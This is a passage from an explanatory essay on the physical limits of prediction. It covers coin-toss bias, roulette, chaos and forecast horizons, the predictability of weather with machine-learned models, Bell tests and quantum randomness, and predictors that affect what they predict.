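Most people also make the coin wobble when they toss it. Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery extended Keller's analysis to coins that spin about a tilted axis. Mahadevan and Yong, in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, explain that an imaginary arrow sticking out of the heads side of such a coin traces a circle. This circle usually lies more on the starting side, as Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) illustrates, so the coin spends more of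 its flight with that side up. In the extreme case, the coin stays flat and never turns over. Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery estimated from films of real tosses that a coin lands on the side it started on about 51% of the time. Diaconis told Science News that a casual observer would need about 10,000 tosses to notice the bias.

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) tested the estimate in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*. For the study, 48 people tossed coins 350,757 times and filmed nearly every toss. The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%, and showed heads 50.0% of the time. Individual throwers' same-side rates ranged from 49% to 60%. The bias shrank as people made more tosses, perhaps because they learned to throw with less wobble.

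Knowing the starting side lowers the best expected Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.24994. For the thrower with a 60% rate, it would fall to 0.24, and for the operator of a perfect coin-flipping machine, it would be 0. The same laws of motion apply in each case, and the forecasters differ only in how much they know about the launch.

A predictor can measure more in roulette, because casinos traditionally accept bets while the ball is moving. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, point out that on a level table the ball always leaves the outer rim at the same speed. A predictor who measures the motion of the ball and the wheel can calculate which part of the wheel will be under the ball when it reaches the metal deflectors. Small and Tse timed the revolutions by hand and predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins. At that rate a gambler would make an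 average of 18% per bet, instead of losing the usual 2.7%, but 22 spins are too few to rule out luck.

They then mounted a camera above the wheel and recorded 700 spins. The ball landed in the predicted pocket more often than chance would easily explain, but the results for 30 of the 37 pockets looked random. The deflectors and the ridges between the pockets scatter the ball and remove much of the advantage. Tilted tables are easier to beat, because the ball tends to leave the rim in the same region each time. The mathematician Edward Thorp worked on the problem with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Thorp claimed an expected gain of 44% on tilted tables using a pocket-sized computer.

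While a coin is in the air or a ball is rolling round the rim, the error in its predicted position grows roughly in proportion to time, or a little faster. Someone who measured a coin's spin ten times more precisely could predict a flight about ten times as long. Once the ball starts bouncing, the same improvement in measurement extends the prediction by much less.

### How chaos limits a forecast

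In a chaotic system, an error grows in proportion to its present size, like a debt at compound interest. An error that starts at δ grows to about

δ·exp(λt)

after time t. The growth rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the forecast horizon is

(1/λ)·ln(Δ/δ).

The prediction horizon therefore grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. In the baker's transformation, the kneading model from earlier, each step doubles the horizontal distance between two nearby points. An observer who knows the starting position to one part in a thousand can follow the point for about ten steps. Each thousandfold improvement in precision adds about ten more.

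Heninger (2023), who co-wrote *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, works out an example with an idealised pinball table. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. A ball bounces among them without friction or loss of speed.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance db. It then strikes the curved edge of a disk at a slightly different place, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The angle of the surface there changes by dθ, which is at least db/R. A bouncing ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrives, so its direction changes by twice as much, 2dθ. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off course by at least

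2L·dθ ≥ (2L/R)·db = 5db.

Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the next disk in the centre might miss it. Measuring the ball's starting position a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces, because 5⁹ is almost two million.

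According to Heninger's derivation, a mind that knows the ball's starting position no more precisely than an atom's width can't predict where the ball will be after about 12 bounces among these disks. This is true even of a mind that knows the laws perfectly and can calculate without limit, because the error would grow in the same way. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, but his derivation supports this only for minds with that limit on precision.

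The figure of 12 bounces is less certain than the reasoning behind it. Heninger justifies the starting error with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a speed. But if that were the only limit, about 22 bounces would be predictable for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second. A better reason to set the starting error near the width of an atom is that the ball and the disks are made of vibrating atoms. Still, measuring the starting position to the quantum limit, which is more than ten million times finer than an atom, would less than double the number of predictable bounces.

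The argument leaves several things open:

- People are not yet at the limit. Heninger allows that a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might predict better than people after about eight bounces.
- A predictor can still give probabilities for where the ball will be after the horizon.
- The limit applies to someone who launches the ball and then only watches, not to a player who can keep correcting its course.
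- Other systems have different growth rates, and some aren't chaotic at all.

Heninger also assumes that a real pinball machine must be harder to predict than his simple one because it is more complicated. This doesn't follow, since friction and gravity can make motion more predictable. For example, a marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. Heninger notes that professional pinball players score most of their points in the parts of the table where the ball moves predictably.

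### Why the weather may have a fixed horizon

Weather forecasters estimate the atmosphere's current state, then calculate how it will change. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) finds that errors in several AI weather models double about every 33 to 37 hours, much as they do in older models, and that the growth slows after about eight days. At that doubling rate, the horizon formula implies that a tenfold improvement in the starting estimate would extend the forecast by about five days.

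In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that more precise measurements might extend weather forecasts by less and less. Air moves in swirls of every size, and the small ones change faster than the large ones. An error in a gust can spread to a thundercloud and then to a whole storm system. Smaller starting errors begin in smaller swirls and grow faster, so there may be a limit to how far ahead we can forecast, however small the error is.

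Suppose an error takes two days to spread from swirls 500 km across to swirls 1,000 km across, and that each halving of the size multiplies the time needed by 0.63, as a standard theory of turbulence implies. An error that starts infinitely small then needs

2 + 2(0.63) + 2(0.63)² + … = 2/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 5.4 days

to reach the largest swirls. The two days are only an illustration, but the sum has a limit whatever the first number is. In this example, forecasters who had measured every swirl down to two kilometres could gain only about two more hours by measuring all the smaller ones.

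Researchers still disagree about whether the real atmosphere behaves like this. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, point out that Lorenz's model left out friction and the temperature contrasts that feed storms, and that he later acknowledged the problem. They trace the familiar two-week limit instead to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors doubled every five days.

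Newer estimates are slightly longer. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that cutting today's errors in the starting conditions to a tenth would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Falko Judt ran detailed models from nearly identical starting conditions and found that the differences stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Buizza and Leutbecher combined many forecasts, which averages out random errors, and found some skill up to about 23 days. All these figures depend on how well the models imitate the atmosphere.

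### Tests with machine-learned weather models

Neural networks trained on about 40 years of weather data now beat the best physics-based models on many measures of accuracy for forecasts of up to two weeks. A network uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict what it will be some hours later, and forecasters feed each prediction back in to forecast further ahead.

Vonich and Hakim used one of these networks, GraphCast, to look for starting states that would have led to much better forecasts. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in weather records, but they cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. When they fitted 61 of the starting states to the following 32 days of weather, the forecasts had practical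 skill for 27.5 days and some detectable skill for 33.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, since choosing the starting states required knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such states exist. They argue that if tiny errors always ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no starting state should have worked for a month. The fit wasn't trivial, because the adjustable starting values numbered only 1.6% of the weather values they had to match.

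But the adjusted states may have compensated for GraphCast's faults instead of correcting errors in the weather record. Vonich and Hakim fed them into another network, Pangu-Weather, and the error in its four-day forecasts fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Part of the gap may have arisen because Pangu-Weather takes as input only one of the two moments that GraphCast uses.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim say that their new results cast doubt on their earlier reading of the 30-day result. Using 36 starting dates, they compared two ways of fitting the next ten days of weather. Adjusting only the starting state reduced GraphCast's error by 79%, and adjusting only the network reduced it by 76%, so they couldn't tell from the improvement which of the two had been wrong. They then accepted changes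 to the starting state only if these also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. On a related measure, GraphCast's gain from the new starting state alone fell from 79% to 31%. Letting the network's adjustments vary from day to day improved the fit further, but also raised the risk that they fit only that particular stretch of weather.

Another objection is that these networks lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz's limit depends on. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI weather models and found that errors spread to larger scales, as they should, but that very small errors grew too slowly at first. GraphCast is chaotic, but it also lacks this fast early growth. Such models can't be used to measure how quickly small errors would ruin a forecast of the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim reply that their adjusted forecasts followed the real weather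 rather than another run of GraphCast, so small-scale errors may affect larger scales only weakly. This would be strong evidence if they could rule out overfitting, but they can't yet.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the networks' accuracy and the missing error growth to what the training data leave out. The study used Lorenz 96, a chaotic mathematical system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them with about one-seventh of the error of a network given the full data. The network with the full data reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors, which made its predictions worse. The other network had apparently learned the usual effect of the fast variables without having to follow them.

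The researchers also trained networks to predict the past. Solving the equations backwards in time fails quickly, because friction erases differences that the calculation would have to restore. But a network trained on real weather had skill up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this too to the missing fast, small-scale motion.

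The official versions of Pangu-Weather fit the same pattern. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time has skill for 9.3 days. The version that moves an hour at a time has skill for only 2.0 days, and tiny errors grow much faster in it. This comparison is less clean than the Lorenz 96 one because the hourly version also creates small-scale variation that is barely present in the training data, so some of its extra error growth may be a fault in the model. Together, the experiments suggest that a better forecaster can improve its predictions by ignoring details it could never follow, but they don't establish how far ahead the real atmosphere is predictable.

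### When the law is slightly wrong

The horizon formula assumes that the forecaster has the right law. A slightly wrong law adds new errors throughout the forecast, and these grow too. If it adds an error of ε per day, the total after t days is about

δ·exp(λt) + (ε/λ)·(exp(λt) − 1).

Even with a perfect measurement (δ = 0), the forecast soon goes wrong about as fast as if the measurement had been off by ε/λ. Measuring much more finely than ε/λ will barely improve the forecast until someone improves the law.

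In Frigg and colleagues' pond example, a slightly wrong law ruined the Freshman's forecasts. The climate scientist Erica Thompson named this problem the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect.

The philosophers Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Eric Winsberg criticised the idea in 2019. The mathematics behind it concerns whether a small change in a law alters the overall pattern of a system's possible motions. They object that the pattern can change without forecasts going badly wrong, or without them going wrong quickly. The pond example proves that a tiny error in a law can ruin a forecast within weeks, but not that this usually happens. Whether it happens in a particular system depends on the size of ε and how the errors grow.

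Forecasters often can't tell whether an error comes from a wrong law or a bad measurement. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the two kinds of error as intertwined in AI models. GraphCast's forecasts improved almost equally whether Vonich and Hakim adjusted the model or its starting data.

### Forecasting the weather and forecasting its statistics

Nobody can predict whether it will rain in a given town on a particular day next November. But if it rains there on 30% of November days, a forecaster who says 30% can expect a Brier score of 0.21, however chaotic the air is. Averages like that 30% depend on sunlight, the oceans and the land, not on the exact state of the air today.

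Some slower parts of the weather stay predictable after individual storms no longer are. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) trained a network to forecast only these slow parts, from two weeks to two months ahead. The network did about as well as the physics-based forecasts of the European weather centre ECMWF, and better on several measures in weeks five and six. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) used one AI model to simulate over 10,000 years of weather and trained a second model on the results. The second model produces a long-range forecast in a single step, with skill comparable to that of the ECMWF system. Neither method relies on predicting individual storms further ahead.

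A weather model can predict the next few days well and still get the long-term statistics wrong. For *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026), Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues ran nine leading AI models forward for a year. Some produced values that grew without limit, some drifted into unrealistic weather, and some stopped reproducing the seasons. The stable models damped small-scale noise, while the unstable ones amplified it.

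The statistics of a chaotic system can also be unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson describe one case in which the statistics change unpredictably over time, and another in which the system can settle into several different kinds of behaviour, depending on exactly how it starts. Even then, some patterns may last, such as the way a turbulent fluid's energy divides between large and small swirls. A superintelligence might find such patterns that people have missed, although it could not recover the details that chaos had made unpredictable.

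### Whether exact starting values exist

So far the error δ has been the gap between what a predictor knows and an exact starting value. The physicists Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin proposed in 2019 that no such exact value exists. Classical physics describes a position with a real number, which has infinitely many digits. Del Santo and Gisin argue that a finite region of space can't hold an infinite amount of information, so only some of the digits are settled at any moment. In their proposal, each remaining binary digit has only a tendency to become 0 or 1 until it becomes definite.

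In most situations this would make no practical difference, because the distant digits affect nothing, but in a chaotic system they soon matter. If the baker's transformation were a real process, each step would depend on a further digit, which might not have been settled at the start. The system would then be indeterministic even though its rule of motion contained no chance, and Laplace's demon could not know its exact initial state because it would not have one.

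The premise about information is open to question, because a theory can use real numbers to describe positions without implying that space stores their digits, just as a map can use coordinates that aren't written on the ground. Del Santo and Gisin also need to explain when a digit becomes definite, which they compare to the measurement problem in quantum mechanics.

Experiments can't decide between the two versions, because every measurement gives only finitely many digits and both versions predict the same results. The forecast horizon would also be the same in both versions for any mind whose instruments have finite precision. The proposal would change only the kind of uncertainty beyond the horizon, which would be ontic if the digits were unsettled and epistemic if they already existed.

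## Quantum chance

Experiments reveal more about quantum randomness than about Del Santo and Gisin's proposal. They have ruled out the simplest explanation that attributes quantum randomness to the observer's limits, in which each particle carries its results from the start, just as a face-down card already has a value.

### The Born rule in one example

An electron has a property called spin. Whichever direction an experimenter measures it along, the result is either "up" or "down". She can prepare an electron that is certain to give up along one direction. If she then measures it along a direction tilted by an angle θ, the probability of up is

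cos²(θ/2).

This is 0.75 at 60° and 0.5 at 90°. It is a case of the Born rule, which turns a system's wave function into probabilities and is named after the physicist Max Born. The wave function, written ψ, describes the system's state in quantum theory. For a particle's position, the rule gives |ψ|², the square of the wave function's size at each place.

At 90° the best expected Brier score is 0.25, as for a fair coin. On the orthodox view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the result does not reveal a spin that the electron already had along the new direction. Einstein instead thought quantum theory was statistical only because it described physical systems incompletely, which would make the uncertainty epistemic.

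In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued for this using what physicists now call entangled particles. In a version of the argument that uses spin, experimenters measure the spins of two such electrons along the same direction and always get opposite results, however far apart the electrons are. Measuring one electron therefore lets them predict the other's result without disturbing it. It seems natural to conclude that the second electron's result was fixed all along.

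### What preset answers can and cannot do

In 1964 the physicist John Bell found that preset answers have consequences that experiments can test. The usual test is called CHSH, after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. Two experimenters, Alice and Bob, each receive one particle of an entangled pair. Each picks one of two directions at random, measures the particle along it, and writes +1 for up or −1 for down.

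Suppose the particles carry preset answers. Alice's particle would give x₀ along her first direction and x₁ along her second, and Bob's would give y₀ or y₁. For any pair,

x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ − x₁y₁ = x₀(y₀ + y₁) + x₁(y₀ − y₁).

Bob's two answers are either equal or opposite. If they are equal, the second bracket is zero, and if they are opposite, the first is zero. The other bracket is always 2 or −2, so the whole sum is too.

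Nobody can measure all four products on one pair, because Alice and Bob can each use only one direction. But if they choose their directions independently of the answers, they can estimate the average of each product from the pairs on which they happened to choose that combination. Writing E for these averages, preset answers imply that

S = E₀₀ + E₀₁ + E₁₀ − E₁₁

cannot exceed 2. The answers may vary from pair to pair by any rule. The limit also holds if each particle carries only odds, as long as its result doesn't depend on what happens at the other station.

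Quantum theory predicts a larger value. If Alice gets up, Bob's particle behaves like one prepared to give down along her direction. By the Born rule, Bob's result matches hers with probability sin²(θ/2), where θ is the angle between their directions, and differs with probability cos²(θ/2). The average product is

sin²(θ/2) − cos²(θ/2) = −cos θ.

Let Alice's directions be at 0° and 90° and Bob's at 225° and 135°. In three of the four combinations, the directions are 135° apart and the average product is 0.707. In the last combination, 90° and 135°, they are 45° apart and the average is −0.707. Adding the first three averages and subtracting the last gives S = 4 × 0.707 = 2√2, or about 2.83.

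The same result can be stated as a game. Alice and Bob win a round if their results match, except when both use their second direction. Then they win if the results differ. They can win at most 75% of rounds on average with preset answers, but about 85% with entangled particles.

### The loophole-free tests

Experiments had exceeded the limit of 2 for decades, but each left a loophole. If a signal could cross between the stations during a trial, one particle could react to the direction chosen for the other. If the detectors missed many particles, the ones they caught might not be typical.

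*Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) reports the first experiment to close both loopholes at once. Two laboratories in Delft, 1,280 metres apart, each held an electron in a diamond. The electrons emitted photons, which met at a third laboratory between the two, where a particular pattern of detections showed that the electrons had become entangled. A trial counted only if this pattern appeared, and every such trial gave a result at both ends. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to cover the distance, and each laboratory chose its measurement direction and finished measuring within that time.

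About six attempts in a billion produced entanglement, so it took 220 hours to complete 245 trials, which gave S = 2.42 ± 0.20. Hensen and colleagues calculated that preset local answers had at most a 3.9% chance of producing a violation this large, even if the devices remembered earlier trials and the choices of direction were slightly predictable.

That is modest evidence by itself, but other groups soon confirmed it. Hensen and colleagues (2016), in *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond*, reported a second run. They noted that two groups had observed violations with widely separated photons less than three months after the first run, and that signs of a violation in rubidium atoms had appeared by the end of 2015.

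### The assumptions behind the limit

The limit of 2 follows from several assumptions, so a violation shows only that at least one of them is false. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) separates three of them, using "hidden variables" to mean any facts about the pair that the wave function leaves out. A fourth assumption, that each measurement has a single result, usually goes unstated.

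- Outcome independence: given the hidden variables, Bob's result doesn't change the probability of Alice's. On the orthodox view this is false. Nothing settles either result in advance, yet the two chance events are linked.
- Parameter independence: given the hidden variables, Bob's choice of direction doesn't change the probability of Alice's result. Without this assumption, hidden facts can settle every result, but Alice's may depend at once on a choice made far away.
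- Measurement independence: the chosen directions have no correlation with the hidden variables. Without it, preset local answers can produce any value of S, because the particles can carry answers suited to the directions they will meet.
- Single results: in the many-worlds interpretation, both results of a measurement occur, so there is no one answer for the particle to have carried.

Bell tests therefore rule out the face-down card but not determinism. They also have an implication for predictors, whichever assumption is false.

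Suppose a machine told Alice, before each trial, all the hidden facts that settle the results. Preset local answers can't give S above 2, so on some trials her result would have to depend on Bob's choice of direction, or his on hers. In the first case, she could work out from her result which direction Bob had just chosen, so Bob could send her messages faster than light. If such messages are impossible, and the directions are independent of the hidden facts, nobody, including a superintelligence, can have usable information that settles every result in advance.

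### Colbeck and Renner's theorem

Bell's argument leaves room for a modest improvement in prediction. For example, some undiscovered fact might let a predictor call a fifty-fifty result correctly three times in four. Colbeck and Renner (2010) argued in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power* that no such fact exists. According to their theorem, once someone knows a system's wave function and the measurement to be made, no further information improves the forecast. The theorem assumes that quantum theory is correct and that experimenters can choose settings uncorrelated with anything outside the choice's "future light cone", the region that a signal from the choice could reach without travelling faster than light.

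The core of the proof extends Bell's test to a long chain of measurement directions. Alice and Bob share an entangled pair whose results always match when they both measure along the same direction in a certain plane. The chain covers a half-turn in that plane in 2N equal steps, and its directions alternate between Alice and Bob. Neighbouring directions are 90°/N apart, so their results disagree with probability sin²(45°/N).

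Now suppose extra information gives Alice's first direction a probability p of up. Because no signal passes between the stations, each side's probability is the same whatever the other side chooses. One step along the chain can then change the probability of up by no more than the probability that the neighbours disagree. After 2N steps the direction has reversed, up has become down, and the probability is 1 − p. Averaged over everything the extra information might be, p and 1 − p can differ by at most

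2N sin²(45°/N).

This is 0.59 for N = 2, 0.20 for N = 6 and 0.012 for N = 100. It shrinks towards zero as N grows, so p must be 1/2.

Real equipment adds a little noise at every step, so experimenters can't make the chain as long as they like. Stuart, Slater and colleagues (2011), in *An experimental test of all theories with predictive power beyond quantum theory*, tried N from 2 to 7 with pairs of photons and got the tightest limit at N = 6. Under that limit, no theory that respects free choice could raise the probability of a correct prediction from 0.5 to more than about 0.69. This excludes a model based on a proposal by the physicist Anthony Leggett, in which the right hidden information would raise the probability to 0.75. The experiment left the locality and detection loopholes open, so the limit holds only if closing them would not change the results. *Orbital Angular Momentum Experimental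 Bound on the Maximum Predictive Power* (2025) extends such limits to measurements with more than two possible outcomes.

### Objections to the theorem

One dispute is about the word "free". Hermens (2020), in *Completely real?*, explains that Colbeck and Renner's free-choice assumption combines two assumptions, measurement independence and parameter independence. Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic theory described below, violates only the second, yet Colbeck and Renner conclude that it conflicts with free choice. Ghirardi and Romano (2013), in *About possible extensions of quantum theory*, call this an inappropriate use of free will. Their objection has merit because nothing in Bohmian mechanics stops an experimenter from choosing a direction independently of the particles. The theorem excludes Bohmian mechanics by assuming that distant choices have no hidden influence.

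A more serious dispute concerns results that are not equally likely. Colbeck and Renner handle these by adding a second measurement. If one result has probability 2/3 and the other 1/3, the extra measurement splits the more likely result in two, leaving three equally likely combinations that the earlier argument covers. Landsman (2015), in *On the Colbeck–Renner Theorem*, found that a rigorous version of this step needs additional assumptions. One is that two nearly identical wave functions must give nearly identical predictions in the rival theory too. Quantum theory meets these assumptions, but a rival might not. Landsman concludes that the theorem restricts rival theories but does not show that quantum mechanics is complete.

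Lin (2025), in *On possible extensions of quantum mechanics*, goes further and calls the step circular, because it assumes that adding the second measurement changes a rival theory's predictive power in the same way as quantum theory's. Lin concludes that quantum forecasts are guaranteed to be the best possible only when they are certain or when all results are equally likely. Johannes Fankhauser, in his doctoral thesis *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024), judges the proof sound for unequally entangled pairs once Hermens's and Landsman's repairs are made. Their verdicts may be compatible, since Lin assumes only that nobody can signal faster than light, while Landsman assumes much more in his version of the proof. Hermens finds no satisfactory proof for a single system with no entangled partner.

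Given these assumptions, therefore, no theory can improve on a fifty-fifty forecast. A better theory could in principle sharpen a forecast of 75%, but nobody has found one.

### What a superior intellect could predict under each interpretation

Interpretations of quantum mechanics disagree about what happens in a measurement. In collapse theories, the wave function jumps at random to one of the possible results. In the best-known version, by Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber, these jumps are part of the basic law of motion and need no observer. Because this uncertainty is ontic, Laplace's demon would know the wave function exactly and still get a Brier score of 0.25 on a fifty-fifty spin measurement.

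In Bohmian mechanics, every particle always has an exact position, and the wave function guides its motion. The theory is deterministic, so a demon outside the universe who knew every position could predict every result. Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghí, in *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty*, argue that no one inside such a universe could do this. Knowledge of a particle has to exist as a record outside the particle, in a brain, a notebook or a computer. They show that, for nearly all starting arrangements of the universe, a particle's position is statistically independent of its surroundings once its wave function is given. So no record can specify the position more precisely than |ψ|² allows. An observer can measure the position precisely, but this changes the wave function, which then spreads out quickly and makes the later position uncertain.

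Dürr and colleagues call this "absolute uncertainty" and say that no present or future technology could reduce it. It is epistemic by the definitions used here, because the facts and laws determine every result, but a superintelligence would be as subject to it as anyone else. Quantum randomness could therefore result from limits on the observer that greater intelligence could not overcome.

Other supporters of the theory think the limit is not absolute. In *Foundations of statistical mechanics and the status of the Born rule* (2019), Valentini argues that the limit holds only in "quantum equilibrium", a state in which particle positions follow the Born rule. An observer with access to particles outside this state could know more than the uncertainty principle allows. Nobody has found such particles, but if they exist, a superintelligence would have good reason to look for them.

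In *Epistemic Boundaries and Quantum Uncertainty*, Fankhauser (2023) imagines an observer, Maggie, with a magic box that predicts Alice's results better than the Born rule does. If Maggie could reliably tell Alice what the box showed, Alice could use it to signal to Bob faster than light. Fankhauser finds that a Bohmian world might allow Maggie her advantage as long as it stays private, because reporting the record would disturb it. Maggie could therefore never prove to anyone that she had this advantage.

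In the many-worlds interpretation, the wave function never collapses, and a measurement leaves one copy of the experimenter seeing up and another seeing down. The demon could calculate the whole wave function with certainty. But if an experimenter asked which result she would see, it could only tell her that there would be a copy of her for each. According to Fankhauser, even knowing the whole wave function would leave her with the Born probabilities. She can do better only in cases that resemble peeking, such as when she has already measured the particle and someone else is about to check her record. Critics of this view have long questioned whether it makes sense to speak of probability when every result happens.

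Superdeterminism keeps local preset answers and gives up measurement independence. The correlation between particles and settings must hold however the experimenters choose the settings, whether by random-number generator, starlight or the letters of a novel. Critics call this a conspiracy built into the beginning of the universe. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025) replies that a finely tuned beginning is only one form the theory could take. The correlation could also be a statistical fluke, or the laws of physics could rule out certain combinations of hidden facts and settings. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) distinguishes superdeterminism from theories in which the choice of setting influences the particles' earlier state.

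Superdeterminism leaves nothing uncertain for the demon. How much a mind inside the world could predict is less clear, because that depends on whether anyone could read the hidden facts before the measurement. A mind that could read them would also learn something about which directions the experimenters would choose. Colbeck and Renner give a device that guesses such choices in advance as an example of evidence that would refute their free-choice assumption.

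### Random numbers that no adversary could have predicted

Bell tests have a practical use, because they limit what anyone could have known about the results beforehand. With N = 2, the chain argument becomes the CHSH test, and the bound becomes 2 − S/2. An adversary who wants to guess one of Alice's results can therefore be right with a probability of at most

3/2 − S/4.

At S = 2 this limit is 1, so the adversary may have written all the results in advance. At Hensen and colleagues' value of 2.42 it is 0.90, and at 2√2 it is 0.79. This calculation lets the adversary use any physics that forbids faster-than-light signals. If the adversary must also obey quantum theory, the limit at 2√2 is 1/2. *Accumulation of Device-Independent Quantum Randomness against Time-Ordered No-Signalling Adversaries* (2025) studies how unpredictability builds up over many trials against the more powerful adversary.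 More computing power doesn't raise the limit, because the formula doesn't include it.

Physicists call this certification device-independent because it works even if the user doesn't trust the equipment's maker. The review *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bierhorst and colleagues extracted 1,024 certified bits from about 55 million trials in roughly ten minutes, using stations 187 metres apart.

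Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024), in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, turned the method into a public service. Entangled photons travel to two stations 110 metres apart, where detectors record 15 million trials a minute. Certifying the 820 bits of unpredictability that the procedure needs takes about 2.7 million trials on average. A computer then uses a seed from a separate public source to condense the record into 512 almost perfectly uniform bits, with an error bound of 2⁻⁶⁴. Over the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts succeeded, and software faults caused most of the failures. Linked public records let outsiders check that nobody altered a step.

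The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- No signal travels faster than light.
- The choices of direction are independent of the equipment.
- The measurements of time and distance are accurate.
- The recording devices are honest and secure.

The second assumption looks circular, since the test seems to need random choices to produce random numbers. *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (2024) reports an experiment with superconducting circuits that needed only imperfectly random choices to produce more random ones. A superintelligence could attack the clocks or the recording devices, or read the numbers once they were published. But it could not have predicted them from anything it knew, unless one of the assumptions failed.

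Other schemes certify randomness by giving a quantum computer a problem that no ordinary computer is thought to be able to solve in time. Quick, correct answers then count as evidence that a quantum process produced them. Like the security of a pseudorandom generator, this guarantee depends on the belief that certain computations are hard. A mind that found a much faster method for ordinary computers could imitate the answers with a fixed rule and know every "random" bit in advance.

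### How much quantum chance reaches everyday events

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, claim that every successful practical use of probability goes back to quantum events. Their first example is colliding balls. Quantum theory sets a minimum error for a ball's aim, and each collision multiplies this error by about 1 + 2l/r, where l is the distance between collisions and r is the ball's radius. For billiard balls a metre apart, the factor is 70. An initial error of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres therefore reaches the size of the ball after eight collisions, and it is then uncertain which ball will be hit next. Reaching that point takes 25 collisions for bumper cars and less than one for molecules of air or water.

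Albrecht and Phillips argue that quantum chance affects a coin toss through the thrower's nerves. The timing of a nerve signal varies by about a millisecond, perhaps because tiny channels in the nerve cells open and close as water molecules jostle them. If quantum chance governs the motion of those molecules, it also governs the timing. Albrecht and Phillips assume a coin 1 cm across, a hand moving at 5 metres a second and a flick that adds another 5. The timing error then changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to make heads and tails equally likely.

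These numbers are hard to accept. A coin launched at 10 metres a second would rise about five metres, and the assumed flick would spin it more than 600 times a second. Diaconis's typical tosses spin 38 times a second. At that rate, the same timing error turns the coin by only about 10°, which would change the result of roughly one toss in twenty. Albrecht and Phillips agree that they have probably neglected significant factors, but some of these could strengthen their case, since a mistimed flick may also be harder or softer.

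A second doubt is whether quantum uncertainty is needed to randomise the molecules. The calculation shows that it would be enough, but ordinary ignorance of where the molecules are would grow in the same way and produce the same statistics.

The physicist Sean Carroll suggested a bet on the millionth digit of π as a counterexample. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the randomness comes from the choice of which digit to bet on, which goes back to quantum events in the person's nerves. That may explain why a series of such bets is fair. But it doesn't cover a bet on one particular uncomputed digit, where the sensible probability is 1/10 and doesn't depend on quantum events.

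Even if Albrecht and Phillips are right about coins, how much quantum chance limits a forecast depends on when the forecaster makes it. Before the thumb moves, quantum events in the nerves may keep even the best possible predictor from knowing the result. Once the coin is in the air, those events are over, and almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the forecaster's ignorance.

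## Predictors that are part of what they predict

A forecast can't change how a coin lands once it is in the air, but it can change an election, a bank run or a share price, because people hear the forecast and act on it. Laplace's demon could avoid affecting what it predicts by watching from outside the world. A real predictor, however intelligent, is part of the world, so its forecasts can affect what happens next.

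### The box that does the opposite

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone tells the box which light it is about to flash, it flashes the other one. A few lines of computer code could do the same. Every prediction that reaches the box is wrong, and better data and faster computers don't help, because the box acts after receiving the prediction.

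A predictor can predict this simple box correctly by keeping the prediction secret. The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that secrecy isn't always enough. He imagined someone who wants above all to avoid being predicted, knows everything the predictor knows and can repeat the predictor's calculation. This person works out the secret prediction and does something else. If the predictor expects this and reverses the prediction, the person repeats that step too. Scriven compared his result to Gödel's theorem that every mathematical system of a certain kind leaves some truths unprovable. More knowledge about a person makes new predictions possible, but at every stage some choices remain unpredictable.

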